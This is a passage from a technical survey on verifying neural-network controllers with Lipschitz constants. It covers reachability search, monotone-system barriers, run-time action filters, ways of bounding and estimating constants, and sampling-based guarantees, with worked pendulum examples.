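The time needed to check one ball of starting states grows only polynomially with the number of state variables and the horizon, but covering a whole region takes exponentially many balls. Li and colleagues therefore also propose certifying just the ball around the current state while the system runs, which they could do ten times a second in their examples. They offer a slower alternative that encloses the dynamics between linear bounds and uses an optimiser to search for the worst disturbed trajectory. It can certify more states because it evaluates the constraints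 directly instead of subtracting L_c·Δ_t.

Later methods replace parts of this argument. *From Global to Local* (2026) estimates the deviation Δ_t from pairs of simulated trajectories, which gives a tighter bound that holds with a stated probability and confidence. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) assumes a bound on how far disturbances can move the vehicle from its undisturbed path, and uses undisturbed runs to obtain a guarantee that is also probabilistic.

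If the simulator is only approximate, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, bound the simulator's error using data from the real system and a Lipschitz constant for that error. They compute a tube around the planned trajectory that contains every possible outcome, and certify the plan only if the whole tube avoids the unsafe set. They prove that no method can guarantee a tube of finite width that always contains the true trajectory without restricting the model error away from the data. This extends the spike problem from one step to a whole plan. In their two test systems, tubes calibrated on past errors could stay narrow after the true trajectory had left them, while the Lipschitz method did not certify plans that led away from the data.

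### Searching over the starting states

*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems* (Zhang, Ruan and Xu, 2023) introduces DeepNNC, a tool that verifies the closed loop without examining its internal workings. DeepNNC treats the state at a chosen time t as a function of the starting state and searches for the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box that should contain every state the system can be in at time t.

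Zhang and colleagues first prove that this function is Lipschitz. Suppose the controller holds its action constant for a period δ, and let L_x and L_u now refer to the rate of change of the state. Over one period, the gap between two trajectories grows by at most the factor

(1 + L_u·L_π·δ)·e^(L_x·δ)

The factors for successive periods multiply, as L_cl does in discrete time.

For the search, take a single starting coordinate between a and b, and let φ be the final value the tool wants to minimise. If φ has Lipschitz constant K, its value anywhere in the interval is at least

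(φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − K·(b − a)/2

The tool computes this bound for every interval, picks the interval with the lowest bound, and runs the system from the point where the bound is attained. This splits the interval in two and raises the bound. The search stops when the lowest bound is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest value found.

The two pendulum observations illustrate this with t equal to one step. Starts of 0.4 and 0.6 led to 0.22 and 0.33, so with K = 1.55 the lowest possible next state for starts between them is 0.275 − 0.155 = 0.12, from a start of about 0.465. Running the stable loop from there gives 0.256, which raises the lower bound to 0.188, closer to the true minimum of 0.22.

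DeepNNC only needs to run the closed loop from chosen starting states and observe the result, without using the equations or the network's weights. It searches separately for each time t, so errors do not build up over time, unlike in methods that pass a set of states through the system step by step. The actual Lipschitz constant of φ may also be far below the product of the one-step factors. For the stable loop, it is 0.0025 after 10 steps, while L_cl^10 is 80.

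However, DeepNNC has to estimate K from the same runs. It multiplies the steepest slope between neighbouring samples by a factor above 1. Zhang and colleagues argue that the result is sound whenever the search stops, but their proof requires K to be large enough, which they show only in the limit of ever denser samples. The two pendulum observations give a slope of 0.55, so a factor of 1.5 gives K = 0.825 and a largest possible next state of 0.3575. The system with the spike also fits these observations, but when started at 0.5 it stays there, above the calculated maximum. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepNNC was on average 56 times as fast as Verisig 2.0, which computes its enclosures from the equations, but DeepNNC's guarantee is weaker because it depends on the estimate of K.

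The search also covers only the chosen times, so ruling out a collision between those times would require a bound on the system's speed. With several uncertain starting coordinates, DeepNNC nests the searches, so each evaluation in the outer search requires a complete inner search. For an airplane model with 12 state variables, Zhang and colleagues let the starting values of six vary between 0.9 and 1 instead of between 0 and 1, which reduces the set of starting states to a millionth of its original volume. They concluded that the controller was unsafe. If a simulated run actually breaks the requirement, this conclusion needs no Lipschitz constant and also applies to the larger set.

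### Letting a few trajectories bound many

A system is monotone if raising any state variable never lowers any state variable at the next step. If x ≤ y in every coordinate, then F(x) ≤ F(y), and the same order holds at all later steps. Two recorded trajectories, one from a low start and one from a high start, therefore enclose every trajectory that starts between them. The enclosure does not need a Lipschitz constant, and its width at each step is the gap between the two recorded trajectories, so it does not grow with L_cl^t.

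*Trajectory-Based Safety of Monotone Systems* (Galarza-Jimenez, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) turns such recordings into barrier functions. Let x̃ be a recorded trajectory. For any state x, let s be the last time at which x ≤ x̃(s), and define P(x) = 1/(s + 1). If x ≤ x̃(s) holds at arbitrarily late times, P(x) is zero, and if it never holds, P(x) takes a fixed value above 1. When x ≤ x̃(s), monotonicity implies that the next state satisfies F(x) ≤ x̃(s+1), so s rises by at least one with every step and P never increases.

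For example, the stable pendulum loop started at 0.6 goes to 0.33, 0.18 and 0.10. The recording is last above the state 0.3 at time 1, so P = 1/2. One step later the state is 0.165. The recording is last above that value at time 2, so P = 1/3. A second function Q works the same way for states above the recording.

The barrier function is a constant plus a weighted sum of the P and Q functions of all recordings, with no negative weights. It never increases along a trajectory, so the crossing condition holds automatically, and only the conditions on the sets of starting and unsafe states remain. The engineer divides these sets into boxes and checks only the corners, which is enough because P can only rise and Q can only fall as the coordinates increase.

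Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues use Lipschitz constants when the system has disturbances. They shift each recording outwards by the disturbance term of the separation bound, with L_x as the growth factor. Unless L_x is below 1, this shift keeps growing and the long-horizon problem returns. The method also assumes that each recorded trajectory stays close to its last observed state forever, which no finite recording can confirm.

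Their main example has five populations that benefit one another, two recordings of 400 steps each, and no simulator. The unsafe states are those in which all five populations are at most 2 or all are at least 8, so the proof would not stop a single species from declining on its own. The printed barrier function is

B(x) = −0.069 + 0.066·Q₁(x) + 0.151·P₂(x)

and it should be positive at every unsafe state. When all five populations equal 2, Q₁ is at most 1 because the first recording starts below that state, and P₂ is about 1/401 because the second recording stays above it. B is then at most −0.003, so the printed function is not a valid certificate. The approach itself is sound, and larger weights relative to the constant term would satisfy the conditions with the same two recordings.

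Monotonicity is a strong assumption for a learned controller. The loop F(x) = 0.55x is monotone, but a pendulum described by angle and velocity is not, because a working controller pushes back harder when the angle increases, which lowers the next velocity.

### Checking each action at run time

If raising an action also never lowers any variable of the next state, the method of Galarza-Jimenez and colleagues can also give a range of safe actions at each state. A filter then corrects a learned policy's actions only when they fall outside this range.

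Kostelac, Wang and Jamshidnejad (2025), in *MPC-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning and Lipschitz-Based Filtering for Structured Nonlinear Systems*, build a filter from stored examples instead. They train a controller for a flexible aircraft wing in simulation, using the full model, and store transitions that satisfied all constraints. Each consists of a state x̄, an action ū and the next state x̄⁺. At run time the controller finds stored states close to the current state x and averages their actions, with more weight on closer states. Before it applies the resulting action u, it computes how far the next state could be from each x̄⁺:

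(1 + T·L_x)·‖x − x̄‖ + T·L_u·‖u − ū‖

T is the length of a time step, and the constants again refer to the rate of change. If this distance is smaller than the distance from x̄⁺ to the edge of the safe set, the action passes. For the discrete-time pendulum, the corresponding formula is 1.05·‖x − x̄‖ + 0.1·‖u − ū‖. The stored step goes from 0.3 to 0.165 under u = −1.5. At a lean of 0.32 with u = −1.4, the next state can differ from 0.165 by at most 0.031, which keeps it far from the limit of 0.5. The calculation takes almost no time, whereas a model-based controller would have to solve an optimisation problem at every step.

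The filter Kostelac and colleagues actually run checks each state variable separately and ignores differences in the other variables. If two pendulum states have the same angle and receive the same action, but their velocities differ by 1 radian per second, their angles differ by about 0.1 radians after 0.1 seconds. The filter's bound for the angle is still zero. Using the full distance avoids this error. Both versions also assume that the current disturbance equals the one in the stored example. A proof must account for any difference by adding the term T·L_d·‖d − d̄‖, where L_d bounds the effect of the disturbance on the rate of change.

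Even a correct check covers only the next step, so the safe set must be one from which a safe action always exists. Otherwise, the system may reach a state where every action fails the test. Kostelac and colleagues then apply a cautious default action or retrain the controller for the current state, but they do not prove that either response is safe or fast enough for a controller that acts a thousand times a second. The filter also needs values for L_x and L_u at every step. It obtains them by slightly changing the state or action and re-evaluating the dynamics, which requires a model at run time. The bound needs the steepest slope between the current state and the stored one, but this method measures the slope only at a single point.

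## Where the Lipschitz constants come from, and how they can be wrong

The proofs so far mostly assume the Lipschitz constants are given. An engineer can bound L_π from the policy's weights, but has to obtain L_x and L_u from physics or data.

### Bounding the policy from its weights

A standard policy network alternates between multiplying by a weight matrix, with a constant vector added, and applying an activation function such as tanh. The norm ‖W‖ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the common activation functions never increase the difference between two inputs. For a network with k weight matrices, the factors multiply:

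L_π ≤ ‖W₁‖·‖W₂‖·…·‖W_k‖

This product takes almost no time to compute, but it can be far too high. Consider a pendulum policy with lean θ and angular velocity ω:

u = −tanh(3θ) − 3·tanh(ω)

The first matrix multiplies θ by 3 and ω by 1, so its norm is 3. The second combines the two results with weights −1 and −3, so its norm is √10 ≈ 3.16, and the product of the norms is about 9.5. The slope of tanh is largest at zero, where it equals 1 and the torque changes by 3 per unit of θ and 3 per unit of ω. The true constant is therefore √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.24. The product would be exact only if the second matrix amplified most strongly what the first had stretched most, but in this network the first stretches the angle most and the second amplifies the velocity most. With L_x = 1.05 and L_u = 0.1, the product gives a closed-loop bound of 2.0 instead of 1.47.

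A tighter bound requires considering the layers together. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab, 2020) does this with a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation problem whose constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. The program represents each neuron only by its smallest and largest slope, which are 0 and 1 for tanh, and finds the smallest L it can prove for every network behaviour consistent with those slopes. For the policy above, it gives √18 ≈ 4.24, the exact Lipschitz constant.

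The program is not always exact. The policy

u = −5·max(0, x) + 5·max(0, −x)

is a roundabout way to write u = −5x with two ReLU neurons. Its constant is 5, but both the product and the semidefinite program give 10, because the program allows both neurons to be active at once, which never happens. Every further hidden layer that passes x on in the same way doubles the product.

A local bound solves this problem. If x is always positive in some region, one neuron is always active there and the other never is, so the program can use both exact slopes and returns 5. The same holds for negative x, so 5 is a valid constant for the whole line. Hashemi and colleagues compute the range of every neuron's input over the region, layer by layer, and convert these ranges into tighter slope limits. In the tanh policy, for example, the slope of tanh(ω) is at most 0.07 wherever ω is above 2, so the torque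 there changes by at most 0.21 per unit of velocity instead of 3. These bounds suit the region-by-region proofs of Hsieh and colleagues. A mixed-integer program can compute the exact local constant of a ReLU network, but Hashemi and colleagues report that this approach quickly becomes intractable as networks grow.

### Networks built to satisfy a chosen constant

The engineer can choose an upper bound γ on L_π before training instead of measuring L_π afterward. Basu and colleagues used a penalty to keep the constant below the chosen bound. Other designs guarantee the bound whatever the network's parameters are. Each layer has a constant of at most 1, and the network multiplies both its input and its output by √γ, so its constant is at most γ.

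Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) compare four types of such layers in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*. Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its norm. If the matrix stretched one direction by 2 and another by 1, it now preserves the first and halves the second. After four layers like this, the second signal may be down to a sixteenth of its original size, so the network's actual constant is often far below the bound γ. "Almost orthogonal" layers rescale the matrix so that it tends to shrink fewer directions. Cayley layers preserve all lengths. They take any square matrix P, form A = P − Pᵀ, and use (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ as the weight matrix. Sandwich layers bound the matrices and the activation function jointly, as the semidefinite program does, so individual matrices may have norms above 1.

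A low constant can prevent the policy from performing its task. The best policy for swinging a pendulum up from hanging reverses the torque abruptly at certain states, which a network with a low constant cannot do. In the experiments of Barbara and colleagues, Sandwich policies with γ = 4 scored about the same as unconstrained ones (a reward of −157 against −153), but γ = 3 clearly harmed performance. The type of layer also mattered. In the video game Pong, a Sandwich policy learned to win with γ = 10, but networks with spectral normalisation or almost orthogonal layers never did with γ of 20 or less.

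In the pendulum system x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + 0.1u(t), gravity increases the lean x by 5% per step. If π(0) = 0 and L_π ≤ 0.5, the torque is at most 0.5·|x| and removes at most 5% of the lean per step, so it can at best cancel the effect of gravity. A stabilising policy therefore needs L_π > 0.5, which puts the bound L_x + L_u·L_π above 1.1. Since a proof of contraction requires a bound below 1, this bound cannot prove that the pendulum loop is contracting, however smooth the policy is.

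Training can reshape a classifier's outputs without changing its decisions, as long as the same class keeps the largest output. Leino (2023), in *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification*, proves that any decision boundary a Lipschitz function can produce has an implementation for which a Lipschitz bound certifies exactly the robust inputs, although ReLU networks generally cannot provide one. In a policy the outputs are the torques themselves, so reshaping them changes what the motor does.

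Talukder and Kumar (2021), in *Robust Stability of Neural-Network Controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, choose the Lipschitz constant to ensure stability. They assume that the engineer knows the structure of the dynamics and a range for each uncertain parameter. From these they compute a Lipschitz bound for the controller and an operating region, then train the network to respect the bound. If the policy is restricted only by a limit on the size of its slope, the guarantee must also cover a policy that never acts, so such a limit can guarantee stability only if the system is already stable without control. An inverted pendulum would first need a conventional stabilising controller, to which the network could add corrections.

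### What a single number leaves out

A Lipschitz constant records the size of a policy's response but not its sign, so u = −5x and u = 5x look alike. A sector or slope constraint keeps the sign. For two states x and y, let d = x − y and e = π(x) − π(y). If the policy's slope always lies between α and β, then

(e − α·d)·(β·d − e) ≥ 0, or −αβ·d² + (α + β)·d·e − e² ≥ 0

The product d·e is positive when the action rises with the state and negative when the action falls as the state rises. A Lipschitz constant L is the special case α = −L and β = L. Then α + β = 0, so the d·e term disappears, leaving L²·d² − e² ≥ 0.

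If the policy's slope lies between −5.5 and −4.5, the closed-loop slope of the system x(t+1) = 1.05x(t) + 0.1u(t) lies between 0.5 and 0.6, which proves stability. If the engineer knows only that L_π = 5.5, the closed-loop slope could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.6. With several state variables, the coefficients become matrices, and the constraint can also record which actions respond to which variables. The constraint may hold only in a stated region, which preserves some information about where in the state space the slope bounds apply.

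The sign of the policy helps only if the engineer also knows which way the action pushes the system. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Verification for Neural Network Controlled Systems*, a paper first released in 2023, obtain this from data by assuming that the unknown system is linear. Their method has three steps:

1. The engineer records states, actions and next states without noise, enough of them to meet the rank condition for linear systems (rank n + m).
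2. A sector constraint replaces each activation function. For tanh, it requires the output to lie between zero and the input.
3. A semidefinite program searches for a quadratic Lyapunov function that decreases for every output the sectors allow.

The policy's weights enter the program unchanged, which preserves their signs and directions. The method needs no Lipschitz constant for the system because the data determine the system's response everywhere.

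One test uses a model of a car staying in its lane, with four state variables and one action. With fewer than five samples, the rank condition fails and the program finds nothing, but with five or more, the result nearly matches the one computed from the equations. Wang and colleagues also tried to prove safety by enclosing the reachable states step by step, but the enclosure grew, and the proof covered only two steps.

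The other example is a pendulum whose policy has 128 tanh neurons, verified from five steps of data close to the target. This test is weaker than it appears because, in the equation as printed, the target angle of 3.14 is the hanging position, where friction makes the pendulum stable without a controller. The pendulum is also nonlinear, so the data satisfy the theorem's assumptions only approximately, and the result applies to a neighbourhood of unspecified size.

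### Physical limits and observed slopes

For nonlinear dynamics, the safest source of L_x and L_u is physics. Suppose the engineer knows that the pendulum is a light rigid rod of length ℓ with a mass m at its end and no friction. Its angular acceleration is

(g/ℓ)·sin θ + u/(m·ℓ²)

If ℓ is at least 0.5 metres and m at least 0.2 kilograms, the acceleration changes by at most 9.8/0.5 = 19.6 per radian of lean and by at most 20 per newton-metre of torque. Over a step of 0.01 seconds with constant torque, the distance between two states grows by at most a factor of e^0.196 ≈ 1.22, which can serve as L_x. The engineer doesn't need the exact length or mass. But the bound assumes the equation has the right form, and a flexible rod or a sticking hinge could make the acceleration change more sharply.

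Without such knowledge, the obvious estimate is the steepest slope in the data. If the system responded with y_i to the state-action pair z_i, the estimate is

L̂ = max ‖y_i − y_j‖ / ‖z_i − z_j‖ over all pairs i ≠ j

By the definition of a Lipschitz constant, the true L is at least as large as each of these ratios. Without noise, L̂ can therefore never exceed L, and in practice it is usually below it. An estimate below L invalidates proofs that rely on it as an upper bound. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for its own control design, a controller designed with too high a constant still stabilises the true system, but one designed with too low a constant may not.

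An estimate from data can fall far below the true constant even for smooth systems. The pendulum's gravity term is proportional to sin θ, which is steepest at the upright position. If all the data come from angles between 1 and 2 radians from upright, no observed slope of this term exceeds 54% of the maximum. Chakrabarty and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the region spanned by the samples contains the steepest point, but a data set alone cannot confirm this. Data from outside the region of interest can make the estimate too large. *Data-Driven Control Policies for Partially Known Systems via Kernelized Lipschitz Learning* (Chakrabarty, Jha and Wang, 2019) gives the example of x³, whose constant is 3 between −1 and 1 but grows without limit as the interval widens.

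*A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) points out that an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant cannot be estimated unless every point has been sampled, because the constant is a maximum over all points. Whatever formula is used, data alone can give only a lower confidence bound, and an upper bound also requires an assumption about the unsampled points.

### How a missed steep region produces a false proof

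Let the closed loop take a pendulum from lean x to lean F(x), where x is between 0 and 1. F(x) = 0.55x except between 0.48 and 0.52, where F rises in a straight line to F(0.5) = 0.5 and then falls in a straight line back to 0.55x. A pendulum released at 0.5 stays there. F rises from 0.264 to 0.5 over a distance of 0.02, so its true Lipschitz constant is 11.8.

The engineer samples at 0.025, 0.075, 0.125, …, 0.975. The covering radius is τ = 0.025, and no sample falls inside the spike. Every pair of samples has slope 0.55, so L̂ = 0.55. With V(x) = |x|, the grid rule uses L_g = 0.55 + 1 = 1.55 and requires V to fall by more than 1.55 × 0.025 ≈ 0.039 at each sample. At a sample x, V falls by 0.45x, so every sample from 0.125 upwards passes. The engineer concludes that V decreases at every lean from 0.1 to 1, but V does not decrease at 0.5.

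Nothing in the calculation reveals the error. With the true constant, the required decrease would have been 0.32, and the samples on either side of the spike would have failed because V falls by only 0.21 and 0.24 there.

A common precaution is to multiply L̂ by a safety factor. In this example, the same samples still pass with a factor of 2. The false conclusion about 0.5 still follows with any factor up to about 15, and the estimate reaches the true constant only at a factor of 21.5. Multiplying by r gives a valid bound only if the system is nowhere more than r times as steep as the steepest observed pair, and applying the factor is not evidence that this is true. A larger factor also requires a finer grid. A factor of 2 raises L_g from 1.55 to 2.1, so the grid must be about 1.35 times as fine along every axis to keep the same margin. With a factor of 15, it must be about 6 times as fine.

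More data reduces the risk in one dimension. The spike occupies 4% of the interval, so the chance that 100 random samples all miss it is only 1.7%. But in six dimensions, a steep region spanning 4% of each axis fills only about four billionths of the volume. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) observes that a single pair of points can make a function's Lipschitz constant arbitrarily high even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. The paper proposes an average constant for learning problems, where rare steep regions contribute little to the expected error. A stability proof cannot use an average, because the pendulum may start in the steep region.

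### Estimators that aim above the largest slope

For a function of one variable, Roman Strongin's estimate, from the 1970s literature on global optimisation, multiplies the steepest slope between neighbouring samples by a fixed safety factor r > 1, as DeepNNC does. Chakrabarty, Jha and Wang (2019) call such overestimates "provably unreliable" even for globally Lipschitz functions.

*Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) instead rounds the largest observed slope up to the next value on a fixed list. If the list is 1, 2, 4, 8 and the true constant is 1.9, a single observed slope above 1 raises the estimate to 2, which is a correct bound. The paper shows that random sampling eventually produces such a slope with high probability. It also shows that estimating the constant gets harder as the dimension grows, whatever the function. An engineer who has seen only slopes below 1 cannot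 tell whether the correct value on the list is 1 or 8.

Wood and Zhang's method of 1996 uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes how to apply it to recorded transitions:

1. Draw n pairs of transitions from the data, and record the largest slope among them.
2. Repeat this m times to obtain m maxima.
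3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and take its upper endpoint a as the estimate of L.

According to the fitted distribution, the probability that a maximum is at most s is

exp(−((a − s)/b)^c) for s < a, and 1 for s ≥ a

The numbers b and c describe the distribution's width and shape. The choice of distribution rests on a theorem that if the distribution of the maxima, suitably rescaled, converges as n grows, the limit belongs to one of three families. *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis* (2022) explains that only the reverse Weibull family has an upper bound, as the slopes of a Lipschitz function must. The endpoint a has an advantage over the raw maximum because it can lie above every observed slope.

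Before using the fit, Knuth and colleagues check it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures how far the observed maxima deviate from the fitted curve, at a significance level of 0.05. A follow-up method, *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (2021), uses a confidence interval to raise the estimate so that it exceeds the true constant with a probability ρ chosen by the user. Most of the constants this method needs describe learned networks, for which the engineer could use guaranteed bounds instead of estimates. The exception is the Lipschitz constant of the model's error, which depends on the real system.

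The probability ρ is only as accurate as the fitted distribution. The theorem holds in the limit of ever larger batches, and passing the test means only that these data did not contradict the distribution. Drawing more batches from the same data also cannot reveal a region that the data missed. In the spike example, every batch drawn from the recorded samples has a largest slope of exactly 0.55.

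Chakrabarty and colleagues drop the assumption about the distribution's form. They compute the slope between every pair of samples and use a smooth kernel to estimate the density of these slopes. Their estimate of L is the largest slope at which this density exceeds a small threshold β, so a lower β gives a higher estimate. They tested the method on five functions of one variable, with 100 runs per setting, and every estimate exceeded the true constant. For |cos(πx)|, whose constant is 3.14, the average estimate with β = 0.01 was 3.36 from 100 samples and 3.25 from 500. These results are encouraging, but none of the five functions is steepest only in a narrow region that samples could easily miss.

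Their theorem on sample complexity is weaker than this record. For n uniformly random samples in q dimensions, a twice differentiable function and a small enough δ, some pair has a slope of at least

(1 − δ)·L − C₀·δ

with a probability of at least 1 − 3·exp(−n·κ·δ^(2q−1)), where κ and C₀ are unknown constants. The theorem shows that the raw maximum approaches L from below, but not that the kernel estimate exceeds it. Halving δ requires twice as many samples in one dimension, 8 times as many in two and 2,048 times as many in six. "Small enough" also depends on the function, since δ has to be small compared with the width of the steepest region.

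If the engineer knew C₀, the inequality would give a true upper bound on L with the stated probability. C₀ depends on how sharply the function curves, and a bound on curvature can also be used to bound L with certainty. Suppose the slope of F changes by at most 10 per unit of x. Between two neighbouring samples 0.05 apart, F has the observed slope of 0.55 at some point, and its slope elsewhere in that interval differs by at most 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. L is therefore at most 1.05 between the first and last samples. This assumption rules out the spike, because the spike's slope changes abruptly. The engineer now has to assume a bound on how fast the slope changes instead of a bound on the slope itself, which helps only if the new bound is easier to justify from the physics.

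### Noise and impacts

With noisy readings, the largest observed slope can also be too high. If each reading may be off by 0.01, two samples 0.001 apart can show a slope of 20 even where the true slope is zero. The estimate grows without limit as the samples get denser. The excess is not a reliable safety margin, because it depends on which samples happen to be close together.

*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for known noise bounds in both inputs and outputs. If the output readings are off by at most ε_y and the input readings by at most ε_z, the triangle inequality gives

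L ≥ (‖y_i − y_j‖ − 2ε_y) / (‖z_i − z_j‖ + 2ε_z)

For the observations 0.4 → 0.22 and 0.6 → 0.33, with exact inputs and output noise of at most ε_y = 0.01, correcting for noise lowers the slope from 0.55 to (0.11 − 0.02)/0.2 = 0.45. The corrected slope is again a lower bound on L, so it may be too small to use safely as the Lipschitz constant.

According to the same paper, after (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) samples, the estimated line fails in less than a fraction ε of cases, with probability above 1 − δ. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, this is 691 samples. The paper infers that the estimate must then be close to the true constant, but this does not follow, because the remaining cases, fewer than 1%, can be arbitrarily steep, like the spike.

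When the system has impacts, there may be no finite Lipschitz constant to estimate. Suppose a pendulum's rod hits a fixed stop at 2 radians per second and rebounds at half that speed. If it starts from two almost identical states, it may hit the stop just before the end of the time step in one case and just miss it in the other. The velocities at the end of the step then differ by 3 radians per second. If the starting states were 0.1 apart, the slope is 30, and if they were 0.001 apart, it is 3,000. Because no finite L holds for all pairs, the grid rule can't be satisfied by any covering radius, however small.

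A jump resembles noise because both produce slopes that grow as the samples get closer. Repeating the same experiment distinguishes them, since noise changes between repetitions and the jump does not. The extreme-value fit can also indicate a jump. Near one, the chance that a random pair of samples has a slope above s falls only as a power of s, which leads to one of the families without an upper limit. But this method, too, requires samples close to the jump.

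Real stops deform a little, so a more detailed model would have a finite constant. If the stop acts like a spring that adds 10,000 radians per second squared of acceleration for every radian of compression, the constant for the rate of change is about 10,000. The formula that gave 1.22 for gravity alone now gives e^100, which is too large to be useful. A practical proof has to treat free motion and contact separately, with a constant for each and a rule for the transition, so the engineer must know where contact begins.

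### What the guarantee may claim

Many of the methods with the strongest guarantees take the Lipschitz constant as given. Strong and colleagues require one that is "known (but not necessarily tight)". They consider this reasonable because many estimators exist, including Strongin's and Wood and Zhang's. However, neither of these provides what the theorem needs. Mulagaleti and Del Prete's algorithm begins by estimating the constants, but they leave how to do so outside the scope of their paper. Zhou and colleagues took theirs from the true equations of the simulated system.

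Some papers pass the problem on to other constants. *Data-driven Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) derives the constant its algorithm needs for a barrier function of the form xᵀPx. If the states have length at most m and one constant L_cl describes the dynamics, the formula becomes

2m·λ·(L_cl² + 1)

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of P. The engineer still has to supply L_cl. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) also requires an upper bound, but remarks that extreme-value theory could estimate it from data.

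Substituting an estimated constant for an assumed one changes the theorem. With an assumed constant L, the property holds for every state in the region if L is a true upper bound. "Deterministic" in the title of Strong and colleagues' paper refers to this step from L to the property. With a constant from an extreme-value fit, the property holds with probability at least ρ if the largest slopes follow the fitted distribution. Chakrabarty, Jha and Wang similarly certify stability "with high probability rather than with certainty". With Strongin's factor, the guarantee has no stated probability and depends on no part of the system being more than r times as steep as the data showed.

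## Statistical guarantees from random samples

Data alone cannot bound a Lipschitz constant from above, but an engineer can obtain a guarantee without this bound by drawing the test states at random. The guarantee then allows the condition to fail on a small set of states, and the effect of those failures depends on how many trajectories pass through the set.

### What random samples can prove

Let g(x) again be the quantity that must be negative, such as the change in V over one step. Papers in this field prove three different statements about it:

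- g(x) < 0 at every state.
- With confidence 1 − β, g(x) < 0 at every state.
- With confidence 1 − β, g(x) < 0 at all but a fraction ε of the states.

With a grid and a true Lipschitz constant, the proof does not need β. In the other two cases, β bounds the probability that an unlucky draw of samples leads the engineer to accept a false claim. This probability is over the random samples, not the system, because for a given V and closed loop the condition either holds everywhere or does not.

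The statement with ε needs surprisingly little data. Suppose the engineer fixes V before sampling, and V fails to fall on more than a fraction ε of the states. One random sample misses this violating set with a probability below 1 − ε, and N independent samples all miss it with a probability below (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). This is no more than β if

N ≥ ln(1/β)/ε

For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, N is 691. If V falls at all 691 samples, the engineer can claim with 99.9% confidence that it falls at 99% or more of the states. N is the same for two state variables and for six, where the grid example needed 3.8 × 10^12 samples. Lowering β to 10^−10 raises N only to 2,303, but halving ε doubles N, and no finite N gives ε = 0.

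The dimension still affects what the guarantee means. In two dimensions, a square that fills 1% of the region is 10% as wide as the region. In six dimensions, a cube that fills 1% is 46% as wide, so a violating set with a small volume can cover almost half the range of every state variable. The violating fraction is also measured under the sampling distribution, so it equals a share of the volume only if that distribution is uniform.

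### When the same samples also choose the certificate

The figure of 691 is wrong if the engineer used those samples to find V. A flexible function can satisfy the condition at every sample it was fitted to and fail at most other states. The scenario approach, a theory of optimisation with randomly sampled constraints, corrects for this when the problem is convex. In the form that Samari and colleagues give, a sufficient number of samples is

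N ≥ (2/ε)·(ln(1/β) + v + 1)

where v is the number of adjustable coefficients. A quadratic polynomial in two state variables has 6 coefficients and needs 2,782 samples for the same ε and β. In six variables it has 28 and needs 7,182.

Alternatively, the engineer can fit V on one set of samples and test it on 691 new ones. This also works for neural networks, whose training is not convex. If V fails and the engineer retrains it, the next test needs new samples, and the chances of a false acceptance add up across tests. Allowing ten attempts with β = 0.0001 each limits the total to 0.001.

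### How a small violating set can catch many trajectories

Suppose a pendulum's closed loop is F(x) = 0.55x for leans x between 0 and 1, except that the hinge sticks between 0.10 and 0.11, where F(x) = x. V(x) = |x| falls at 99% of the states, but a pendulum that starts at 0.19 moves to 0.1045 and stays there. All starts between 0.182 and 0.200, between 0.331 and 0.364, and between 0.601 and 0.661 get stuck in this way. Together with the sticking interval itself, these ranges make up 12% of all starts.

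The share of starts that fail can be much larger than the share of states where V does not fall. If the loop brought every lean above 0.11 to exactly 0.11 in one step, V would still fall at 99% of the states, but 90% of the starts would never return to upright.

This happens because trajectories don't spread evenly over the region. A stabilising controller draws them together, so trajectories from a large set of starts can pass through a much smaller set. If F shrinks distances to 55% at each step, each step backwards enlarges the set of starts by a factor of 1/0.55 ≈ 1.8 in one dimension and about 36 in six. The same problem affects safety. If the pendulum fell over whenever it entered the interval from 0.10 to 0.11, every start whose trajectory enters that interval would be unsafe.

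Samari and colleagues warn that the scenario guarantee cannot exclude rare but critical violations. One remedy is to show that no violating set exists. Another is to sample whole trajectories, so that the violating fraction is a fraction of initial states rather than of individual states.

### Excluding violations with a Lipschitz constant

Suppose V falls by more than 0.05 at every random sample and L_g = 2.55, as in the grid example. If V failed to fall at some state x, then g(x) ≥ 0, and g would exceed −0.05 at every state less than r = 0.05/2.55 ≈ 0.0196 away. Any sample in that ball would have failed the test. The Lipschitz constant thus sets a minimum size for the set of states that fail the test if V fails to fall anywhere, and enough random samples will probably land in that set.

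Let κ(r) be the smallest fraction of the region covered by any ball of radius r centred in it. If V is fixed in advance, N ≥ ln(1/β)/κ(r) samples are enough to show with confidence 1 − β that V falls at every state. The guarantee no longer excludes a fraction ε of the states, but the number of samples again depends on the dimension n, because κ(r) shrinks like r^n.

In the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, the worst centre for the ball is a corner, where only a quarter of the ball is inside the square. So κ(r) = πr²/16 ≈ 0.000075, and β = 0.001 requires about 92,000 samples, compared with 5,300 for the grid. In six dimensions, the random method needs about 9.6 × 10^13 samples, 25 times as many as the grid.

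For a certificate fitted to the samples, Samari and colleagues state the corresponding condition as

μ* + L_g·κ⁻¹(ε) ≤ 0

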